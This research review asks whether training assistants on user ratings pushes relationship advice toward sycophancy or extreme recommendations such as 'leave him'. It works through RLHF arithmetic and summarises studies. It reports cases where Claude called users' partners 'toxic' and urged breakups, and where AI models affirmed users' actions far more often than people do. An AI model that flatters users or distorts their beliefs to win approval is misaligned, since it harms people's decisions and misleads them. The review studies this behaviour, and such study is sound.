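The best evidence on YouTube-style recommendations comes from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched political videos on a copy of YouTube. In three of the experiments, each video led to four recommendations. Some participants got two that agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got three. Getting three instead of two raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 among those conservatives chose. Their views on gun control and the minimum wage barely moved, and the few detectable shifts were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment assigned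 some people a series of increasingly extreme videos. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't rule out an effect that builds over months.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no detectable difference.

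The algorithm showed more conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans, and people who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. People still see posts from accounts they follow after they turn the algorithm off, which could explain why their opinions didn't move back. It could also explain why Meta's experiment found no effect, since those users had already been on an algorithmic feed. Alternatively, people who choose a newest-first feed may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

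The kind of content also matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views up or down in people's X feeds. Among the 1,256 people who completed the experiment, those who saw fewer such posts for a week felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. So feeds can change political feelings, but the effects are usually small, and several good experiments found none.

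These results are weak evidence about whether assistants' advice will drift. Training can change what an assistant recommends without changing anyone's mind, just as the website in the first example promoted "leaving" to visitors whose tastes stayed the same. Changes in users' beliefs matter for whether the drift does harm. They could also speed up the drift if people who often read "leave him" began to rate that advice higher.

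None of these experiments compared a recommender that repeatedly retrained on its users' clicks with an otherwise identical one that didn't. The prediction that narrowing accumulates with each round of training is therefore still based on simulations.

### From recommenders to assistants

As with recommender systems, users can only rate the answers an assistant gives them. Suppose a million people ask whether to leave their partner, 2% of the answers suggest a trial separation, and one answer in a thousand gets a heart, roughly the rate at Meta. The developer then has about 20 hearts for trial separations. If training cuts the suggestion to 0.2% of answers, the next million conversations will produce about two. The reward model must then estimate the suggestion's value from other answers, and if the estimate is too low, there will be little new data to correct it. Good but uncommon advice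 could disappear this way, making answers converge.

The cruder loop, in which showing something more often makes it look more popular, should be weaker for assistants. Meta's reward model was also trained on answers without hearts, so an assistant that said "leave him" twice as often would get twice as many hearts for that advice but also twice as many answers without them. If a website had likewise counted the times each video was shown but not clicked, and had adjusted for position on the page, its two videos would have looked equally popular.

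Assistants also explore a little without anyone planning it, because they can answer the same question in different ways. But as training makes one recommendation more likely, they try the alternatives less often. A growing pool of items is also harder to arrange for an assistant. It can phrase its answer to the woman with the forgotten birthday in many ways, but it has a limited number of things to recommend, such as leaving, talking, waiting or seeing a counsellor.

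The simulations also retrain far more often than assistant developers do. At the pace of OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, Chaney's 90 rounds of retraining would take about 18 years. Drift could appear sooner in an assistant, because one update may change it much more than one round changes a simulated recommender. Still, the slower pace gives developers time to check each version.

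A bigger difference is that a recommender ranks existing items separately for each user, while an assistant writes new text for everybody using the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A YouTube viewer who gets tired of partisan videos can change her own recommendations by watching something else. If other users' ratings have made an assistant more likely to say "leave him", she gets that version even if she has never rated anything. She can ask for a more balanced answer but can't retrain the assistant. Separate clusters like those in the model by Tang and colleagues could still appear, but only if the assistant detected each user's leaning.

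YouTube can also recommend only videos that somebody has made. If angry videos do well, creators may make more of them, but that takes time. Feed experiments mostly miss this effect because changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what creators make. An assistant writes its own answers, so training it for approval directly changes what it produces. It could even start giving blunter advice than any that users have rated, based only on the reward model's prediction of how they would react.

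## Mathematical results on when approval shifts advice

A reward model pushes an assistant toward "leave him" only if answers that say so tend to score higher than the assistant's other answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact form of this condition. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model and a penalty. The paper focuses on agreement with users' false beliefs, but its result covers any behaviour that researchers can measure on a scale with fixed ends, including whether an answer recommends leaving, and how forcefully.

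### The condition, step by step

The exact solution given earlier for two competing answers extends to any number of them. Training multiplies the reference model's probability of giving each answer by a weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The weight is

exp(pressure × score)

where the pressure is 1 ÷ β, so a weaker penalty means more pressure.

Suppose the reference model advises the woman with the forgotten birthday to leave 20% of the time and to talk first 80% of the time. The reward model scores "leave" at 0.60 and "talk first" at 0.50, perhaps because it predicts that those shares of users would press thumbs-up. At a pressure of 5, the weights are exp(5 × 0.60), about 20.1, and exp(5 × 0.50), about 12.2. The average weight, counting each answer as often as the reference model gives it, is 0.2 × 20.1 + 0.8 × 12.2, or 13.8. Training therefore raises the share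 of "leave" from 20% to 0.2 × 20.1 ÷ 13.8, or 29%.

The same steps work for any behaviour. Its average after training is the average of behaviour × weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old average gives the main result:

change in behaviour = covariance of behaviour and weight ÷ average weight

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, taken here over the reference model's answers. In the example it is 4.02 − 0.2 × 13.8, or 1.26, and dividing by 13.8 gives the rise of nine percentage points. Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weights among the reference model's answers.

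Under weak pressure the weight is close to 1 + pressure × score, so the share of answers recommending "leave" rises if their mean score is higher than that of the other answers. A developer could check this before training by collecting a few hundred answers to the same question, sorting them by recommendation and comparing the mean scores.

The size of the change also depends on how often the assistant already gives the advice. If it advises "leave" in a share p of its answers, the covariance contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. One round of training therefore has little effect on an assistant that almost always gives the same advice about a forgotten birthday. With the scores above, one round raises the share of "leave" answers from 50% to 62%, but only from 1% to 1.6%.

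### Where the gap in scores comes from

The reward model learns its scores from people, so Shapira and colleagues asked what kind of bias in raters produces the gap in mean scores between agreeing and correcting answers. They assumed that raters compare two answers at a time. Only pairs with one answer of each kind can show which kind raters prefer. For each such pair, they converted the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then averaged over all these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap. If the formula is only roughly right, the gap still has the same sign as the average, as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

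A very small bias in raters' choices is enough to shift advice. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.10 means that raters choose "leave" over "talk first" 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that preference from an even split with the usual 95% confidence would take about 1,500 comparisons on that one question.

However, winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher mean score. If nine-tenths of the "leave" answers are thoughtful and beat "talk first" 60% of the time, while the rest are crude and win 1% of the time, "leave" wins 54% of comparisons. But its mean score is about 0.09 lower, because under the formula a 1% win rate implies a huge score difference. Very weak training would make "leave" slightly rarer by cutting the crude answers. At a pressure of 1, the thoughtful answers dominate and "leave" becomes more common. So a developer who checks only mean scores could wrongly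 predict whether training makes "leave" more or less common.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, but they haven't tested this. Thumbs-ups come from the person who asked, while annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. If the conjecture is right, reward models trained on annotators' comparisons understate how much thumbs-ups favour agreement.

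A bias toward agreement leads a model to mirror each user's view rather than favour one side of a question. The formula also covers drift toward one side, if the behaviour measured is "recommends leaving" instead of "agrees with the user".

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. In others, the user challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to correct the user. Public reward models then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

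They then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to agree with the user's mistake where agreement had scored higher on average, and less likely where correction had scored higher. The model also agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

The results support the predicted direction, though mostly for selecting answers rather than training on them. The agreeing answers may also have scored well because of their encouraging tone. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so a preference for agreement is common but far from universal, at least in models trained on annotators' choices. Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding was that selecting high-scoring answers hardly changed the share of risky ones. The formula predicts this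 result when a preference model has no gap on those questions.

### Repeating the training

One round took "leave" from 20% to 29%. What happens next depends, as before, on which model the developer uses as the reference.

| Rounds of training | "Leave", if each new model becomes the next reference | "Leave", if the original stays the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 53% | 29% |
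| 5 | 75% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% |

Making each new model the next reference is called re-anchoring. It resets the penalty to zero at the start of every round, so each round multiplies the odds of "leave" by another exp(0.5), or 1.65. Five rounds at a pressure of 5 have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 25. Re-anchoring also gradually weakens the protection that comes from certainty. An assistant that initially says "leave" 1% of the time says it 60% of the time after ten rounds.

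With the original reference, every round moves the model toward the same point, where the effect of the scores balances the penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in training on right-or-wrong checks that are sometimes wrong. Without an anchor, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, while a penalty tied to a fixed reference gives one stable point in between. In the birthday example, that point can still move if the ratings change. If the score gap doubled to 0.20, "leave" would settle at 40%.

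A developer can re-anchor without using a reference model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which people pick their favourite of several outputs and the next model trains only on the picks. The image generator Midjourney works a bit like this, since it offers four pictures and people enlarge the one they like. Ferbach and colleagues proved that as the number of options grows, several rounds of this loop become equivalent to one round of RLHF with the pressure multiplied by the number of rounds. With four options, "leave" would rise from 20% to 26% in the first round instead of 29%. Tuning a fresh base model on the answers people liked best from an old assistant could have a similar effect.

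Mixing in examples from the original assistant limits this shift. If half of each round's training examples came from the original assistant and half were answers selected from a very large number of options, "leave" would level off at about 32%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that reference data can keep the model within a bounded distance of where it started, while its average score still rises.

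In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on a small language model. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters and judged fresh answers in each round. When each round continued from the previous model, the models moved further from the original and their answers became less varied. Their answers scored well on the reward model used in training but poorly on the larger one, and the models didn't recover in later rounds. When each round restarted from the original model, and the reward model was trained on all the ratings collected so far, the results improved, though the gains became small after three rounds.

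This supports the arithmetic on re-anchoring, but it is also evidence that repeated training need not cause runaway drift, because fresh ratings corrected many of the reward model's mistakes and brought it closer to what the raters liked. If users really prefer "leave him", more ratings will train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

### A second reward that pulls the other way

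Suppose the developer also uses a second reward model, based on written principles, that gives "leave" 0.50 and "talk first" 0.60. When the developer adds the two sets of scores, both answers get 1.10, so "leave" stays at 20% for any number of rounds.

If the developer halves the weight on the second reward, a gap of 0.05 reappears. One round raises "leave" to 24%, five rounds with re-anchoring raise it to 47%, and ten raise it to 75%. Without the second reward, ten rounds again raise it to 97%. A developer can weaken the second reward unintentionally, because if the weights must add up to 1, adding an approval signal takes weight from the others. OpenAI believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its April 2025 update weakened a signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

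The two gaps also have to cancel on each kind of question. A second reward that offsets the average preference for "leave" could be too weak on questions about forgotten birthdays and too strong on questions about violent partners. The average share of "leave" answers would then stay constant while the advice got worse in both cases.

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when a company and its users both repeatedly select answers. If they have the same favourites, variety disappears quickly. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. For instance, if the company likes "talk first" and "try counselling" best, and users like "leave" and "try counselling" best, everyone is eventually advised to try counselling. If they have no favourites in common, the company determines which answers survive and users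 can only choose among those.

The company has the advantage in that last case because the loop trains the model directly on the company's selection. When a developer adds two scores instead, as in the birthday example, whichever side has the larger gap wins. Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of the kind they studied can do all three of the following: keep the answers that only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the first model.

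Shapira and colleagues designed a second reward specifically to stop the drift, an agreement penalty that they subtract from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = log(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of the others) ÷ pressure

The penalty is zero if training would reduce agreement anyway. For a user who hopes to hear "leave", the example gives a penalty of log(20.1 ÷ 12.2) ÷ 5 = 0.10, which equals the score gap. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the models that agree no more than the reference model does, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour the kinder or better explained ones.

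The penalty would be harder to use in practice. Training needs a detector that recognises agreement, even when the user only hints at an opinion and the assistant mildly endorses it. An assistant could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single average penalty.

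The penalty is hard to use for relationship advice because it applies only when the user's belief is false, and nobody can label "I should leave him" as true or false from one person's account. Applying it to every user would discourage the assistant from agreeing with a woman who rightly thinks she is in danger. It also keeps agreement at the reference model's level, which may already be too high. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried the penalty in training.

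### What the example simplifies

The scores, the pressure and the number of rounds in the example are invented, and the speed of drift depends heavily on them. With a score gap of 0.01 instead of 0.10, "leave" would need a hundred re-anchored rounds to reach 97%, or twenty years at five updates a year. The example also keeps the gap constant, though users' tastes might change.

It also assumes that training reaches the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues make the same assumption, and also assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited ratings. Real training often stops early, which would make the shift smaller. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the exact solution, a weak penalty can drive it toward a few high-scoring answers. In that case, real training would lose more variety than the formula predicts.

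The formula treats each question separately, but an assistant uses the same weights to answer all of them. If users reward blunt answers about code, the assistant's relationship advice might become blunter too, even if users never rated it. Training on other subjects could instead dilute the effect of relationship ratings.

Some training methods also ignore the size of the gap. When training favours the highest-scoring of several drafts, as Meta's did, an answer that always leads by 0.001 wins as often as one that always leads by 0.10. In practice, scores also vary with length, tone and detail, so a tiny lead would rarely determine which draft scores highest. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar covariance result for this kind of selection, using an answer's rank instead of its exact score.

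### When approval leads to an extreme, and when to the middle

The behaviour in the covariance formula can also be the strength of the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Strength 1 is "keep an eye on it", 3 is "tell him this has to change", and 5 is "leave tonight and block his number". At first, the assistant gives advice of each strength equally often. In one case, the score rises steadily from 0.50 at strength 1 to 0.60 at strength 5. In the other, it peaks at 0.60 at strength 3 and falls evenly to 0.50 at strengths 1 and 5. The table shows the results after ten rounds with re-anchoring at a pressure of 5.

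| Strength of advice | Start | If approval rises with strength | If approval peaks in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 20% | under 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 6% | 85% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 20% | 71% | 1% |

When users approve more of stronger advice, training raises the average strength from 3 to 4.6 and moves the assistant toward the most extreme advice it could already give. When approval is highest for advice of middling strength, the average stays at exactly 3, but most of the variety disappears. In this second case, an assistant that started out too blunt would become milder, because training moves advice toward the peak from either side.

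Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that repeated selection in their loop concentrates on the highest-scoring answers the first model could give. If several answers tie for the top score, they keep their original proportions. Selecting for approval therefore reduces the variety of advice, but it doesn't necessarily make the advice extreme, because the outcome depends on which advice people like best.

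The reward model can be wrong about where approval peaks. Users might like strength 4 best and find strength 5 alarming, but if the old assistant rarely gave advice that strong, the reward model would have few ratings of it. The model might then extend the upward trend, and training would make the advice stronger than users like. New ratings of the overly strong advice should correct this, much as fresh ratings helped in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. New ratings would not help if users actually liked the strongest advice best.

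### How pooling raters can favour the majority

The calculations so far give each answer one score, as if all users agreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree for reasons missing from the training data, a reward model trained on comparisons in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule here scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to each alternative.

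Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but hurts poorer students a lot. A relationship assistant could similarly learn to leave out a line about where to get help with abuse. If the line mildly annoys 80 users out of 100, a loss of 1 each, and is worth 20 to each of the others, it does far more good than harm, but a response that includes it still loses 80% of comparisons.

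The theorem is about comparisons, but thumbs-up ratings have a similar weakness. A user can give an answer only one thumbs-up, whether they found it slightly pleasant or their safety depended on it.

With more than two options, Borda count can also favour a compromise over the option most raters prefer. If 60% of raters rank "leave" first, "talk first" second and counselling third, while 40% rank "talk first" first, counselling second and "leave" last, then "leave" beats each alternative 60% of the time. "Talk first" beats "leave" only 40% of the time but beats counselling every time, so it gets the highest average, 70%. Without counselling in the comparisons, "leave" would win, so the result can depend on which drafts the developer shows people.

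Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the ranking does match average benefit if people's disagreements are spread the same way for every answer. That seems unlikely here, because people probably disagree much more about "leave him" than about "tell him you were hurt". They also proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. However, giving less weight to strong feelings helps stop a small, fervent group from dictating everyone's advice.

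When the reward model scores one answer above another, training can exaggerate the difference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the assistant virtually ignores the minority's preference. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training has no penalty for departing from the reference model, the best-scoring assistant gives that answer every time. Even with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, an assistant would give an answer more than 99% of the time if 70% of raters preferred it. At β = 1, it would give that answer 70% of the time, matching the raters.

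The trained model also keeps some of the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model recommends "leave" only 20% of the time, then at β = 1 a 70% preference for "leave" raises this to just 37%. Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models often assigned a much higher probability to one of two randomly generated responses than to the other. But these were probabilities of exact texts, and long texts are always improbable, so the finding doesn't show that the models nearly always made the same recommendation.

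*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising the average score, which the penalty can only oppose. Trained assistants seem to vary less than they should. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that more than 94% of calls gave the same option on prompts that required an even spread of choices.

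Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the assistant gives different answers in proportion to raters' preferences. On two fairly small models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. They had to restrict the method to natural-sounding text because the plain version could produce gibberish, including one sample that repeated "thank" dozens of times.

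Matching would be a strange way to give relationship advice even if it worked perfectly. If 70% of raters preferred "leave", the assistant would randomly tell 70% of women with the same story to leave and 30% to talk first. The raters may have disagreed because the story left out something the assistant could ask the woman about, such as whether her partner forgets every year or has just lost his job.

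## Experiments and rating data on which advice people approve of

The calculations about the forgotten birthday assumed that "leave" scores slightly higher than "talk first". The studies below measure a similar gap, between people's ratings of an assistant that takes their side and one that doesn't. People tend to rate agreement higher, which should push a model toward agreeing with each user. It is less clear that ratings favour any single recommendation.

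### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and checked whether each answer endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The human answers endorsed it 39% of the time.

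On the paper's advice questions, the AI models endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time on average, more than twice the human rate of 39%. The paper's chart labels each model with its distance from the human rate, which The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly reads as percentage points. These distances range from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most agreeable, with an average of 48. The abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* takes to mean that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. That interpretation would put the models at about 58% on the advice questions, which doesn't match the chart.

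The figure of 49 appears to be an average of this result and two others. In one, the models cleared 51% of 2,000 people whom readers of r/AmITheAsshole had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, the models endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions they were told about, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the rate for advice questions leaves out answers that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers clearly took a side, and the 87% applies only to those. On the forum posts, the models had to reply with only a verdict, and a coin toss would also have cleared half the posters. The 51% shows that the models missed faults that forum readers saw, but showing that they lean toward the poster would require comparing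 it with how often they blame people the forum had cleared.

### How people rate agreement and criticism

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. Some read GPT-4o's original reply, which took their side, and others read a version rewritten in the same style to make the forum's case against them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

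The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after agreement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
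| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the adviser more when it agreed with them. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault if the adviser had agreed with them, compared with 75% if it had criticised them.

In the live chats, agreement raised the quality rating by less than half a point, even though the other chatbot was told to condemn the user's behaviour. The published margin of error implies that ratings varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. If ratings followed a bell curve, a user of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher rating than a user of the critical one about 59% of the time. That preference is modest, but it is stronger than the 52.5% preference that raised the share of "leave" answers from 20% to 97% in ten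 re-anchored rounds.

A friendly tone probably doesn't fully explain why people prefer agreement. In the first experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a warm, informal reply and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how participants rated the reply's quality. So training a model to gush less might not remove the reward for agreeing.

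The experiments didn't include a balanced chatbot, which limits what we can learn from them about training. An assistant usually chooses between drafts that agree with the user a little more or a little less, rather than between calling the woman with the forgotten birthday entirely right and calling her morally unacceptable. The gap in ratings between two similar drafts could be much smaller. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as a form of approval, so a balanced answer might please users nearly as much as an agreeing one. Training on ratings would then push a model less toward agreement.

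The experiments also didn't vary which decision participants wanted to hear, so they can't show whether ratings favour "leave" over "stay". However, the agreeing answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Hearing only their own side confirmed may make people who complain about a partner more willing to leave, even if the assistant never recommends it.

### An ordinary chatbot compared with both

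In a study by Hall and Hart (2026), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its usual settings. This account comes from Lee (2026), a Korean blog post titled *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It's people who choose AI that agrees").

People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

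Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so "much the same" could hide a small gap. If the two are close, making today's assistants even more agreeable may barely raise their ratings. The main effect would be lower ratings for a developer who tried to make an assistant challenge people more often. That would help explain why sycophancy persists, but would only weakly support the idea that it keeps growing.

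The experiment also covered a single conversation and measured whether people felt they had learned something, not whether they made better decisions. Someone may come to value a good challenge a few weeks after hearing it, and ratings collected right after the first chat would miss that.

### What annotators preferred

Earlier evidence comes from the paid annotators whose choices trained the first assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer from each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated or implied views. They then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the annotators' choices.

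The model correctly predicted which answer annotators chose in 71% of the pairs it hadn't seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

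This is close to the 59% estimated from the live chats, although the people, questions and methods were different. In both cases people favoured agreement moderately, and other qualities can outweigh it. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues selected answers using the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Part of what helped here is that raters can penalise a false claim about history, for example. Relationship advice lacks this check because a rater can't look up whether the boyfriend is selfish or just forgetful.

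### Thumbs-ups in real conversations

The largest study of real ratings is *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic-led analysis of Claude conversations introduced earlier. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which the assistant risked confirming a false belief, making a moral judgment for the user, or taking over a personal decision or message. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since one level separates "mild" conversations from the "moderate" ones that the study flagged.

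Severe cases were rare among the 1.5 million conversations, which took place over one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to carry at least a moderate risk, at about 8%, compared with under 1% for software development.

Some of the severe cases closely resemble the advice on r/relationship_advice. Over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users "you must leave" or "block them". The users had asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and they rarely pushed back. Some ended relationships based on these judgments. The study doesn't report how often Claude gave the opposite advice, so we can't tell from these cases whether its advice leaned toward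 breakups overall.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. All three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held within every subject, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal chats more generously than coding help. But flagged conversations may differ from others on the same subject in ways that also attract thumbs-ups. For example, someone who has talked about their troubles for an hour may give a thumbs-up because they are grateful for the company, whatever the assistant recommended.

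The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had apparently acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

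The low ratings in those cases partly result from the method, because the researchers searched for expressions of regret, among other signs. They still show that ratings can reflect harm when users notice it in time. If the woman with the forgotten birthday sends a breakup text that Claude drafted and regrets it an hour later, she might return to the chat and press thumbs-down. But the advice will count as a success in the training data if she has already pressed thumbs-up and never comes back. Someone who has come to believe something false about her boyfriend has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know it is false.

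In the preference-model test described earlier, selecting high-scoring answers barely changed the share of risky ones. The test also included two artificial scorers, one that always chose a risky answer if there was one and one that always avoided them, to show how far selection could have moved the share in either direction. The 360 test prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled the answers was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A developer who added raw thumbs-ups as a separate signal might still introduce a preference for risky answers that Anthropic's preference model lacked.

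### Why risky conversations became more common in 2025

The rated conversations took place from late 2024 to late 2025, and the researchers flagged a growing share of them over that time. The rise was steepest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months. A change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly. Signs of actual harm also became more common in the summer, then declined toward the end of the year.

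Drift caused by approval ratings might look like this, but several other explanations also fit. People brought more personal questions to Claude as the year went on, though that can't be the whole explanation, because the flagged share also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability, such as distress or isolation. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become steadily harder. They think it more plausible that users had grown comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or that different people were leaving ratings.

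Better models could also raise the share of conversations flagged as risky without giving worse advice. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about basic mistakes and 50 are risky. If a new model halves the mistakes, users rate only 750 conversations, and the same 50 risky ones make up 6.7% of the total instead of 5%.

An agreeable assistant could also change who stays to rate it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that agreed with them. Suppose half of an assistant's users like agreement and half prefer to be challenged, and that each month 95% of the first group stay but only 90% of the second. After a year, about two-thirds of the remaining users like agreement, although nobody's tastes have changed. Their ratings would reward agreement more strongly than before. If the developer trained on those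 ratings, the effect could accumulate, but the flagged share might rise even if the developer ignored them.

Asking old and new versions of Claude the same questions would help separate these explanations, but the study only observed conversations as they happened. It does not attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Whether people follow the advice and feel better later

People's approval of advice matters more if they also follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

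Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 60% said the same, which suggests that people try much of what a chatbot suggests. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user raised the overall figure from 74% to 78%.

The advice had no detectable lasting benefit for well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who act on suggestions were already more ready to improve their lives.

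Well-being after three weeks is an imperfect test of relationship advice, because people may be miserable for months after rightly leaving a bad relationship or feel relieved for a while after wrongly staying in one. The researchers also filtered out harmful answers before anyone saw them, and participants reported their own behaviour. The trial still shows that liking or following advice is not good evidence that it helped.

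It also gives some reason to doubt that people only want their own views repeated. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. The chatbot's overall level of sycophancy didn't predict whether they followed its advice, although flattery did when examined separately. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons for it were poor. If thumbs-ups follow the same pattern, a new idea with a good argument could earn approval too.

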